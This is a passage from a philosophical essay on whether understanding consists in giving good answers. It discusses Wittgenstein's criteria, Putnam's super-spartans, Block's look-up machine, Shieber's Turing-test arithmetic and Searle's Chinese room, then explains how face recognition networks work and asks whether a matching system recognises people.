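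In *Wittgenstein on Understanding* (1992), Warren Goldfarb reads the passages as meant to persuade people that understanding is, "in some sense", not a particular or definite state or process. He admits that this needs clarifying, since people do speak of states of understanding and it would be absurd to deny that such states exist. John McDowell thinks Goldfarb still concedes too little, because understanding a word can be a definite state of a person. In McDowell's view, this state looks mysterious only to someone who assumes that it must be a bare inner item, which would then need an interpretation to connect it with future uses of the word.

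Goldfarb and McDowell disagree partly about whether there is a fact that the pupil understands, over and above the circumstances in which people say so. Brandt (2014), in *How Not to Read Philosophical Investigations*, agrees with McDowell that Wittgenstein did not deny such facts, but argues that both men neglect Wittgenstein's positive claim that understanding is a kind of ability. Brandt seems right about the text, and this reading makes McDowell's point less mysterious. It can be a definite fact that a woman can swim, even though no swimming is going on inside her while she is asleep.

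Sabramiz, in *Later Wittgenstein on Understanding as a Matter of Mind*, goes further and reads Wittgenstein as denying that understanding is a disposition of the brain. The remark about two criteria gives a reason not to assume that "he understands" describes the brain, but it does not rule out that some brain state could be connected with understanding in the right way.

### What counts as showing that someone understands

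However these readers define understanding, a teacher has to be able to tell when a pupil has it. Wittgenstein says that "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria". A criterion for understanding is something that counts as showing it because of what "understand" means. The teacher might reasonably wonder whether someone knew the word "understand" if they asked what continuing a series correctly and explaining each step had to do with understanding it.

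In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933 and 1934, Wittgenstein distinguishes the criteria that define something from its symptoms, which people have found from experience to accompany it. If doctors define a throat infection by a bacillus, for example, finding the bacillus is the criterion and an inflamed throat is a symptom. In practice, he says, doctors often couldn't say which was which without making an arbitrary decision.

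Many philosophers add that a criterion gives good evidence, but that further facts can defeat it. A pupil writes 41, 55, 71, and the teacher concludes that he understands. Then she finds the answer sheet under his desk and withdraws her conclusion. If he shows her that he worked out the numbers before he saw the sheet, she can again conclude that he understands. Each discovery changes what his answers show, and no list could include every discovery that might do so.

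It is uncertain how much of this comes from Wittgenstein. Wright, who had earlier tried to sharpen the idea, says in *Second Thoughts about Criteria* (1984) that he has become much less confident that it was Wittgenstein's. It is also unclear how seeing the pupil satisfy the criterion can give the teacher knowledge that he understands, if he could satisfy it and still not understand.

McDowell answers this in a 1982 lecture, *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge*. He says that a pupil with a hidden answer sheet only seems to satisfy the criteria for understanding. When a pupil really understands, on McDowell's view, the teacher can see that he does, and doesn't have to infer it from a performance that would be the same if he were cheating. McDowell thinks her evidence can still be better when the pupil is honest, even though the two cases may look alike to her.

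A sceptic may ask how the teacher can have better evidence in the honest case if she cannot tell it from the dishonest one. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* raises this objection and suggests that McDowell's premises are inconsistent. His reply to the sceptic grants that a genuine experience and an illusory one can be indistinguishable, but it needs a view of knowledge that seems to conflict with that. McDowell can say that what the teacher sees in the two cases can still differ, even if she cannot notice the difference. This position is possible, but it doesn't help her detect dishonesty, so she would be wise to ask another question on both McDowell's account and the one he rejects.

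### Inferring understanding from behaviour

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor (1965), in *Operationalism and ordinary language*, argue that people do not need criteria at all to apply words for mental states. They think Wittgenstein relied on a version of operationalism, the view that a word gets its meaning from the tests people use to decide whether it applies, as if "length" just meant what a ruler measures. They think this led him to logical behaviourism.

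They compare knowledge of other minds with physics. When a physicist sees a streak of droplets in a cloud chamber, she concludes that a charged particle passed through, because that best explains the streak given the rest of the theory. Nobody has to define "charged particle" by such streaks. People similarly explain one another's behaviour with a whole system of beliefs, desires and sensations, and accept an explanation because it is simple and makes good predictions. This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals.

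Teachers do reason like this. The pupil who wrote 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 hasn't explained his numbers, but they make sense if he takes *n*² to mean twice *n*. The teacher can test this by asking him for 7², and if he says 14, it is hard to think of a better explanation. Chihara and Fodor's account also explains why the answer sheet matters, since copying from it would explain a pupil's correct numbers even if he didn't understand them.

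A defender of criteria can reply that the teacher and the physicist learnt their words differently. The physicist could already speak when she learnt the theory. A child learns "understands" when adults ask whether he has understood and show him what they will accept as a yes. He does not first see meaningless movements and then look for a theory to explain them. Chihara and Fodor think that children do acquire something like a theory when they learn to talk about minds. How children learn these words is partly an empirical question, so neither side can settle it just by thinking about the teacher's case.

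The reply is stronger on what understanding explains. Saying that a pupil writes 41 *because* he understands the series does explain something, since it rules out luck and copying, but it doesn't explain how he does it. His understanding could be an ability and still be part of the best explanation of his answers, just as a woman's ability to swim explains why she didn't drown. So even if an inference entitles people to say that others understand, it does not follow that understanding is a hidden process.

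### People who never show pain

Putnam attacks the link between mental words and behaviour more directly, by comparing mental words to names of diseases. After scientists discovered that a virus causes polio, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had it. Putnam argues that "polio" had not changed its meaning, because even before the discovery doctors could sensibly say that a virus might be responsible, or that a textbook case might turn out not to be polio. The word meant whatever disease was normally responsible for certain symptoms. He thinks that "pain" similarly refers to what normally causes people to wince and groan. A cause is not made up of its effects, so pain could occur without wincing or groaning.

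Putnam then imagines "super-spartans", who for ideological reasons have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat, though they will mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. To meet the objection that their children would still cry, he supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and already disapproving of such displays. He also imagines a world where nobody admits to having pains or even to knowing the word. These people think to themselves that the pain is unbearable and that screaming would disgrace the family, but they never show it. Putnam concludes that nothing about behaviour follows from "she is in pain" alone, not even about how people normally behave.

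Putnam grants that nobody could tell from their behaviour whether such people were in pain, but he argues that there could be other evidence. He imagines scientists decoding waves from human brains into unspoken thoughts, and finding that the waves from these people decode into complaints about pain. Scientists accept that there is cadmium in the sun because sunlight contains spectral lines that heated cadmium produces on earth, although no one has heated cadmium on the sun. They could accept the decoded thoughts for similar reasons. Putnam adds that they could still be wrong, since a different kind of wave might decode into jokes about fooling the investigators.

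Wittgenstein had already argued that if people had no characteristic expression of pain, their ordinary ways of talking about it would lose their point. He compares this to weighing cheese to set its price, which would be pointless if lumps of cheese kept growing and shrinking for no reason. Elsewhere he adds that no one could teach a child the word "toothache". Putnam can accept all this, since he distinguishes what must be true for people to talk about pain as they do from what must be true for pain to exist.

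A better reply is that groaning after an injury can count as showing pain because of what "pain" means, even if not everyone in pain groans. Putnam's example refutes the view that pain must normally lead to pain behaviour, but not the view that the meaning of "pain" makes such behaviour a reason to say that a person is in pain. He would reject that view too, because he thinks that experience could lead people to revise any of the signs they use. But the silent sufferers don't show that every sign could be revised, and his description of them still relies on a link with behaviour, since they long to scream. He also allows that pain may have a logical connection with the desire to avoid it.

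The example is also less persuasive about understanding. People who never write down a series may fully understand it, because they could continue it in their heads. But suppose someone has never been able to continue the series in any way, even in her head, or to tell a right continuation from a wrong one. It is hard to say what her understanding of the series would be, whereas it is easy to imagine a severe pain that never shows.

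### What a brain scan could change

Suppose neuroscientists find a pattern of connections in the brain of every pupil they test who can continue such series, and in no one else. Then they scan Anna, who continues every series correctly and explains each step but lacks the pattern.

Baker and Hacker would call the pattern a symptom of understanding. The scientists, like researchers on face recognition, found it by relying on what people say and do, so they cannot use it to overrule the same kind of evidence in Anna's case. If they decided that only people with the pattern understand, they would be giving the word "understand" a new meaning. On Goldfarb's reading, too, finding the pattern in other pupils would not show that their understanding consists in it. For McDowell, the pattern may be part of what enables them to understand, but Anna's teacher can know that she understands without the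 scientists' findings. Kripke's sceptic would not accept any scan as an answer, because a brain pattern does not by itself determine whether 41 or 161 is correct.

If Putnam's account of polio applies to understanding, Anna could in principle lack what everyone else has. He doesn't have to draw that conclusion, because his account allows a disease to have several causes. Putnam also mentions his own alternative, that a mental state depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. On that view, Anna's brain might be organised in the relevant way without the pattern. Chihara and Fodor would add the scan to the rest of the evidence and ask what best explains her answers. Since she can explain each step, the most likely conclusion is that there is more than one way for a brain to do this.

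A different scan would matter much more if it showed that Anna was retrieving each number and explanation from a memorised list. Her teacher would then have a reason to doubt that Anna understood the series, much as she would after finding an answer sheet. The teacher could test this doubt by giving Anna a series that was not on the list.

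## Could two systems give the same answers although only one understands?

Any list that Anna could memorise would leave out some questions, but philosophers have imagined a machine with a stored table that holds a sensible reply to everything anybody could type. No question would reveal that the machine was only looking up its replies. If such a machine understands nothing, understanding cannot simply be the ability to give good answers.

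### What the imitation game replaced

The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea of judging a machine by its conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He started from the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, he said, an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could do well at an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

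Turing did not claim that winning the imitation game proves that a machine thinks. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether it thinks, but was near enough for his purposes. He also accepted that a machine might think and still fail, since its thinking might be quite unlike a person's. Gonçalves (2020) argues that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment and never proposed it as a way to decide whether a machine is intelligent.

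Philosophers have still discussed the Turing test as a test of intelligence, with reason. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes James Moor's point that nobody can judge whether the test is a good replacement without comparing it with the question it replaces.

### The machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, attacks the view that intelligence is just the ability to pass such a test. Block first improves the view by leaving out the human judge, because people are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum found this with a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's improved version defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly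 to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He says "capacity" because someone who is paralysed, or who pretends to be stupid, still has it. By "intelligence" he means having any thought or reason at all, so a machine without it could not understand what it typed.

This definition is harder to attack than a behavioural definition of pain. Putnam's super-spartans hide their pain, and an actor can fake pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could keep up a perfect pretence of it.

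Block describes a machine that could. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. A huge team of programmers goes through them and records every one in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. If the programmers have done their job, it will respond sensibly to anything. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956.)

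Block's machine only compares what the interrogator types with stored records until it finds one that matches. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". So two systems could have the same capacity to answer although only one of them thinks, and whether a system thinks depends partly on how it produces its answers.

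Block rejects the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it. He compares his machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Spectators take Jones for a genius until they learn his method. But the source of the answers is not essential. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same recordings had come about by a cosmic accident, because all it does is search them.

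His conclusion allows an intelligent system to work differently from a human brain. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make good films but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only one way of producing answers, so his argument gives no reason to doubt that Anna understands just because her brain is unusual.

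Anna's teacher would not say that a pupil who copied every number from an answer sheet understood the series, and a longer sheet would hardly change her mind. This counts against saying that the machine understands, though someone who equates understanding with the ability to answer could still insist that it does.

### How large the table would be

Suppose that a conversation has 1,000 words, or about five minutes of speech, and that there are only two acceptable ways to continue at each word. The number of possible conversations is then

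2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need about 10²²¹ universes. The conversations would outnumber the atoms by the 266th word.

Even a more compact table would be too large. Block describes a version that works like a branching tree, storing each shared opening once and keeping a single reply to each remark. If the interrogator contributes half the words, only those 500 words create new branches, but that still leaves 2⁵⁰⁰ conversations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

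Two choices per word is also a very low estimate. Block cites George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour-long test might contain 100 such sentences, which would give (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

### What a pass shows about the inside

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing a test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks passing can still show that a real machine has not simply memorised its answers.

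A judge hears only a few of the conversations that a machine might have to handle. Shieber compares her to someone throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, it would be surprising if less than half of the board were red. Similarly, suppose that a machine would respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible tests. If the judge picks *k* of these tests at random, the chance that it does well in more than three quarters of them is less than

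e^(−*k*/16).

For 100 tests this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 tests it is about 1 in 10²⁷. After enough tests, the judge has strong evidence that the machine could also handle a great many conversations she never tried. A machine that relied on memory alone would need to have stored them. Storing only half of them would hardly be more feasible, since half of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 2⁹⁹⁹.

Shieber then estimates how much any machine could store. He assumes that one bit, a single 0 or 1, takes up at least the smallest volume that physics might allow, and concludes that the universe could hold no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about five bits per word, as if each word were a choice among 32 equally likely ones. At that rate, the number of possible conversations reaches 10²⁰⁰ after about 133 words, which he rounds up to 140. People say that much in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold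 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the number of possible conversations would exceed that at 800 words.

A table that filled the universe would also be far too slow, since a signal from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the longest test a memorising machine could pass falls from about 37 seconds to 27. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, it falls to less than six seconds.

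A judge can thus learn from a five-minute test, without opening the machine, that it isn't looking up its answers, but not what it does instead. Shieber admits that another argument might still show that passing isn't enough for intelligence.

Shieber's calculation also assumes that the judge picks her tests at random from all possible tests, whereas real judges tend to begin with common exchanges such as greetings and questions about the weather. Block suggests combining a small table with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. The combined program would not have to be perfect, because people in a long test also misread questions, get bored and ramble. Shieber's figures for pure memorising do not rule out such a hybrid, so the judge should ask strange questions and follow up the answers. She should also choose the questions herself, because someone who only reads a transcript cannot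 tell whether the questioner kept to topics that the machine was known to handle well.

### Why a merely possible machine is enough

Block had already answered the objection that his machine could not exist. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys, having a heart would not be the same as having kidneys, and an imaginary animal with only one of them would show the difference.

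Block adds that his machine might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides. Shieber is probably right about that, but Block's main argument doesn't depend on the machine being physically possible.

A defender of the test could instead redefine intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly without needing a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block welcomes this as a concession, because the new condition concerns how the machine works inside. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) similarly suggests limiting a machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a person's. He compares the look-up machine to one that stores the best move for each of about 10⁴⁰ chess positions and never thinks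 about chess. His limit would make the test fairer, but it is also a condition on what is inside the machine.

Block and Shieber can therefore both be right. Intelligence does not consist in the capacity to answer, but no machine that could actually exist would pass a long enough test by memorising alone.

### The Chinese room

In John Searle's best-known example, someone also gives good answers without understanding, but the example does not depend on a table. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't. Its supporters claimed that it literally understood the story.

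Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He identifies the Chinese symbols only by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. He does not know that one batch is a story and another is a set of questions about it. The rules are so good that his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, by reading them. People outside receive equally good answers in both languages, but he understands only the English ones.

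The rules in Searle's Chinese room could make the man draw inferences, keep notes or revise earlier conclusions, and the rulebook could be fairly short. Searle's claim covers "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", because a person could follow any of them without understanding Chinese. Shieber's calculation therefore doesn't answer him. Block also disagrees with Searle, since he thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, provided their internal states affect one another as a thinker's do. Block's view allows a better program to make the difference between a machine that thinks and one that doesn't, while Searle holds that no program could do so by itself.

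Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do. He says that an artificial thinking machine would need causal powers equal to a brain's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that he later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and that the original argument does not directly support this version.

### The system and the robot

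Turing had already described a "paper machine", in which a person follows written instructions for choosing chess moves and need not know that they are chess moves. That person does not know how to play chess, but perhaps the person, instructions and paper together are playing it. According to the systems reply, the man in the Chinese room is likewise only one part of a system that includes the rules and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese.

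Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle also finds it incredible that a man and some pieces of paper could together understand what the man does not. He argues that if input, output and a program between them were enough for a mind, minds would be everywhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, one of his examples is the stomach, whose digestion can be described as information processing.

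The memorising step is weaker than it looks, because something inside a person can do what the person can't, as PH's reactions to faces he could not name showed. A person can also understand something that their parts don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of his brain cells is conscious. Even if those cells thought only in Chinese, Cole himself might still understand English.

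Searle does better when he asks for a reason to believe that a second understander exists. The man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system has only rules about which squiggle follows which. If the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that its answers are good, the systems reply assumes what it was supposed to prove. But asking the man can't settle whether there is one understander or two either. He says in English that he understands no Chinese, but if someone asked him in Chinese, the answer would be that he understands it perfectly well.

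According to the robot reply, words get their meaning partly from causal connections with the things they are about. The room has no such connections to hamburgers, so supporters of the reply propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. The robot could then see a hamburger, pick it up and notice that it was burnt.

Searle answers that supporters of this proposal, by adding something to the program, concede that a program alone is not enough. He is right about that. He also imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on following the rules. Here he again looks for understanding in the man, though the proposal's supporters attribute it to the whole robot. They can say that the man's ignorance matters no more than a single brain cell's.

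### Different from understanding, but good evidence of it

Even if these arguments succeed, and understanding does not consist in giving good answers, good answers can still be good evidence of understanding. Ruth's calling out "Daniel!" was not the same as recognising him, but it was good evidence that she had recognised him, because strangers seldom read a name off a suitcase and shout it.

How good the evidence is depends on how often a system without understanding would give the same answers. In terms of odds,

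odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with understanding ÷ chance of passing without it).

Suppose a judge thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a system's understanding anything. Systems that understand pass her test 90% of the time, and only one in a million of the others do. A pass is then 900,000 times as likely from a system that understands as from one that doesn't, so after a pass the odds are 900 to 1 in favour of understanding. If one in ten of the others pass, a pass is only 9 times as likely from a system that understands, and the odds are still about 111 to 1 against. A system can pass without understanding in both cases, so that possibility alone cannot make the evidence poor.

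Block's machine shows that passing without understanding is possible in principle, but it gives no reason to think the chance is large. Weizenbaum's program does, at least for short chats with people who suspect nothing. How much a pass shows also depends on how the judges run the test. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. If the judges cut that connection, the program cannot pass, so the same answers from another machine become better evidence of understanding.

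If Searle is right that no program is ever enough for understanding, a judge who knows that a system has nothing except a program should start with zero odds that it understands, and no number of good answers will raise them. This follows from his claim about programs, not from the difference between behaviour and understanding, so the same judge could still take a stranger's fluent Chinese as excellent evidence that the stranger understands it. Some critics objected that people can know only from behaviour that anyone else understands Chinese. Searle replied that he was asking what people attribute to one another when they say that someone understands, not how they know it.

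## Does a face recognition system recognise anyone?

Nobody will ever build Block's look-up machine, but airports and police forces already use machines that identify people by comparing their faces with stored ones. Researchers disagree about whether the human brain makes any such comparison. Engineers designed these machines to make one, so the only doubt is whether matching a face amounts to recognising someone.

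### From a photograph to a score

Suppose the railway company has a photograph of Daniel on file, and a camera on the platform takes another as he steps off the train. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the usual steps. The software finds the face in the new picture and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth are roughly where they are in every other picture. A neural network then turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually a few hundred). The network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. An embedding is like a position in Valentine's face space, except that training determines the dimensions. The system has already made such a list from the photograph on file. It scores how similar the two lists are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

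A common way to compare the lists is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products gives the cosine.

With only three numbers per face, Daniel's stored embedding might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). One new photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and another gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to the stored embedding are

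(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0) = 0.96

(0.6 × 0) + (0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.48

The angles are about 16 and 61 degrees. If the threshold is 0.7, the system reports that the photograph scoring 0.96 shows Daniel and the one scoring 0.48 does not.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that scores are not probabilities and that each developer uses its own scale, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that two photographs show the same person. Testers interpret a score by measuring how often photographs of two different people reach it, which is called the false match rate. The system's owner sets the threshold a score must reach to count as a match. Raising it lowers the false match rate but makes the system miss more pairs that do show the same person.

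### How the network learns

Nobody tells the network which features of a face to measure. Its developers give it photographs labelled by person and adjust its connections until pictures of one person get similar embeddings and pictures of different people do not. *FaceNet* (2015) did this with three photographs at a time, two of the same person (*a* and *p*) and one of somebody else (*n*). Training aims for

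‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² + *α* < ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖²

where *f*(*a*) is the embedding of photograph *a*, the double bars stand for straight-line distance, and *α* is a safety margin. For arrows of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two new photographs in the example are 0.08 and 1.04 from Daniel's stored one. With a margin of 0.2, the network passes, since 0.28 is less than 1.04. If the stranger's photograph were only 0.2 away, the network would fail, and training would move Daniel's two pictures closer together and the stranger's further off.

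An earlier method trained networks to place every picture of a person at a single point. *FaceNet* required only that they be closer to one another than to pictures of anyone else, which allows for variation in how one person looks.

Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, worked with angles instead. During training, each person has a direction of their own. As *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) sets out, the network incurs a penalty for each photograph, which is

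−log [ *e*^(*s* cos(*θ* + *m*)) ÷ ( *e*^(*s* cos(*θ* + *m*)) + Σ *e*^(*s* cos *θⱼ*) ) ]

Here *θ* is the angle between the photograph and its own person's direction, the *θⱼ* are its angles to everybody else's, *s* is a scaling factor and *m* is the margin. The penalty is small only if *θ* + *m* is clearly smaller than every *θⱼ*. Suppose a photograph is 40 degrees from the right person's direction and 60 from the nearest wrong one. It is already closer to the right one, but a margin of 30 degrees makes the 40 count as 70, so training keeps moving it closer.

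A network trained in this way also works on people who were not in its training photographs, so the railway company can add Daniel with a single picture and no retraining. Years of seeing Daniel changed how Ruth's brain responds to new views of him, but adding him to the system did not change how the network responds to his face. The system only stored a list of numbers and a label for him. It compares everyone's face the way Ruth compares photographs of strangers.

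### One face against ten million

Checking Daniel against his own photograph takes one comparison. Finding out who he is, if the system has no name to start from, normally takes one comparison for every stored face. With a false match rate of one in a million and ten million stored faces, the expected number of false matches in each search is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the comparisons are independent, a search for somebody who isn't on file will return no match only about once in 22,000 attempts. To limit false matches to one search in a thousand, the system would need a false match rate of about one in ten billion. The face recognition company ROC has argued that even one in a million may now be too lenient a standard for testing, and has proposed one in ten million or one in a hundred million.

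According to NIST, some systems organise the stored embeddings into a graph or an index so that a search needs far fewer comparisons than working through the whole file, and their false matches may stay level as the file grows. In many of these systems, Daniel's score depends both on how alike his two photographs are and on who else is on file.

Police investigators have traditionally used no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, and a person looks through them. If the wanted man isn't on file, the system still returns eight faces, all of them wrong.

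### Present accuracy

Grother illustrates the progress of the past decade with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score that 48% of pairs of photographs of different people would also reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one such pair in two million would reach.

He also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a file of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, when given pictures that included a full profile and a photograph taken seventeen years after the portrait. But one picture did not bring up his portrait among the first fifty faces, and for another only one algorithm found it, in fifteenth place. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor pictures, long-term ageing, injuries, children's faces and twins. A man who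 has aged twenty years is therefore still a hard case for the machine, as he would be for Ruth.

Overall error rates are very low. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were on file, when set so that one in a thousand searches for people not on file produced a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells such systems, announced that it had come first in NIST's search among 12 million people, and that its errors in another test, on visa and border photographs, had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates.

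False match rates differ widely between groups, which an average doesn't show. NIST found that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, matched portraits of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and portraits of two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. With 1,000 such women on file, a search for another woman from that group would return about 14 false matches. With 1,000 such men on file, only about one search in sixteen for another man from that group would return any. A real search would use a stricter threshold, but NIST still found large differences when it tested searches at stricter thresholds.

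Leading algorithms generally make more false matches among African and Asian people, women, the old and the very young, though some algorithms vary little. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches come mostly from real likeness between faces and occur even with perfect photographs, and that a group can fare worse if the training pictures included few of its members. Missed matches depend more on bad photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall traveller.

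### Do the networks see faces as people do?

People also tend to confuse faces from groups they have seldom seen. Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained to identify faces share this weakness and, like people, do much worse with upside-down faces. Networks trained to sort objects did not show the same effects. But a network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars, which suggests that the difficulty with upside-down images comes from practice at a task and is not peculiar to faces.

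Some face recognition networks are also sensitive to the distances between facial features, which psychologists have long regarded as a mark of human expertise with faces. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, altered photographs either by changing these distances or by giving a face somebody else's eyes or mouth. Both changes affected the embeddings of two networks, but changing the distances affected them more.

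People see faces in things that have none, such as electric sockets. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different combinations of tasks and compared them with people's behaviour and magnetic recordings of their brain activity. Networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed human-like responses to face-like objects, which fits Gupta and Dobs's suggestion that people see these faces because their visual system has to do both jobs.

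Embeddings from a network trained on identity also carry other information about a face. In earlier work, O'Toole and colleagues found that they carry information about the angle of the head, and *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy* notes that the higher layers of such networks also carry gender and age. Conversely, *Challenging the Classical View* reports that a network trained only to label expressions came to carry information about identity, which is a further reason to doubt the separate routes for identity and expression in Bruce and Young's model.

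Wang, Cao and colleagues (*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, 2022) found units in one face recognition network that responded selectively to particular people. These units also helped to distinguish faces that were new to the network, so they are not like a cell that fires only for Halle Berry.

Networks and people do not always agree. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023) asked 87 people whether pairs of photographs, including some of identical twins, showed the same person. Their network did better than the people did. But Grother shows that a picture of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a clear photograph of somebody else. A person shown the same picture would probably say it was too poor to judge.

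All this evidence concerns the network that produces the embedding. It gives some support to the idea that human face perception has its traits because people need to tell faces apart, but much less to the idea that the brain then compares the result with a stored list, because engineers add the file and the threshold afterwards. A network could closely resemble Ruth's visual system even if she has nothing like the railway company's file.

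### Has it recognised Daniel?

If the system matches a new photograph to Daniel, it has picked him out from millions of people. When a person can do that reliably, across changes of lighting and angle, others readily say that she recognises him. Block's defence of his Martians would also cover a machine that recognises faces by an unusual method. Wittgenstein's regress argument doesn't apply to comparisons made by a mechanism.

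A face recognition algorithm can correctly match two pictures that are wrongly labelled as different people. Grother notes that some apparent false matches among NIST's 12 million mugshots come from records that list one person under two identities.

However, the system knows nothing about the man it has found. A file can hold whatever information its owner attaches to a face, and one of NIST's sample entries reads only "unknown seen London", with a date. A match with that entry shows that the same man has turned up again, but still nobody knows who he is, just as Mandler's passenger did not know who the butcher was. Even a name in the file is only a label, so if a clerk swapped Daniel's name with the guard's, the system would report the guard's name with the same score as before. Ruth would notice the mistake at once, because she knows many things about Daniel that do not fit the guard.

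The system also does very little with a match. A ticket gate opens for Daniel as it does for every other passenger on file. Engineers could connect the system to the booking records, so that it greeted him by name and warned him that his connection was late. It would then behave more like Ruth, but it would still compare the two embeddings in the same way. If the connected system recognises Daniel and the original does not, recognising him requires more than the match.

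The threshold causes a different problem for anyone who thinks that the match is the recognition. Suppose Daniel's new photograph scores 0.75. With the threshold at 0.7, the system reports a match. If the company then raises the threshold to 0.8, the same photograph still scores 0.75 but no longer produces a match. It would be strange if a change of company policy had decided whether the system recognised him.

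A defender can reply that the system's ability lies in scoring pictures of Daniel higher than pictures of other people, and that the threshold only controls what it reports. People's caution varies too, so a witness who would greet a man in the street may refuse to identify him in court. This is a good reply, but it makes recognition an ability shown across many pictures, and the match on the platform is just one use of that ability.

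The system seems to have part of what people call recognition. It can tell whether two photographs show the same person, often better than people can, and whether a face has turned up before. It does not know who anyone is the way Ruth knows who Daniel is. Grother uses "recognition" for finding out who is in an image and "analysis" for questions such as how old the person is. The system does recognise people in that technical sense, and the usage is harmless unless someone concludes that the system is acquainted with them.

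In ordinary language, what happens on the platform is identification. A guard who has never met Daniel and reads his name off the screen has identified him but not recognised him. The machine works much as the police do when they identify a criminal from his photograph. It shows that comparing a face with a stored description can be enough to find out whose face it is.

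## Do Wittgenstein's arguments allow a machine to understand?

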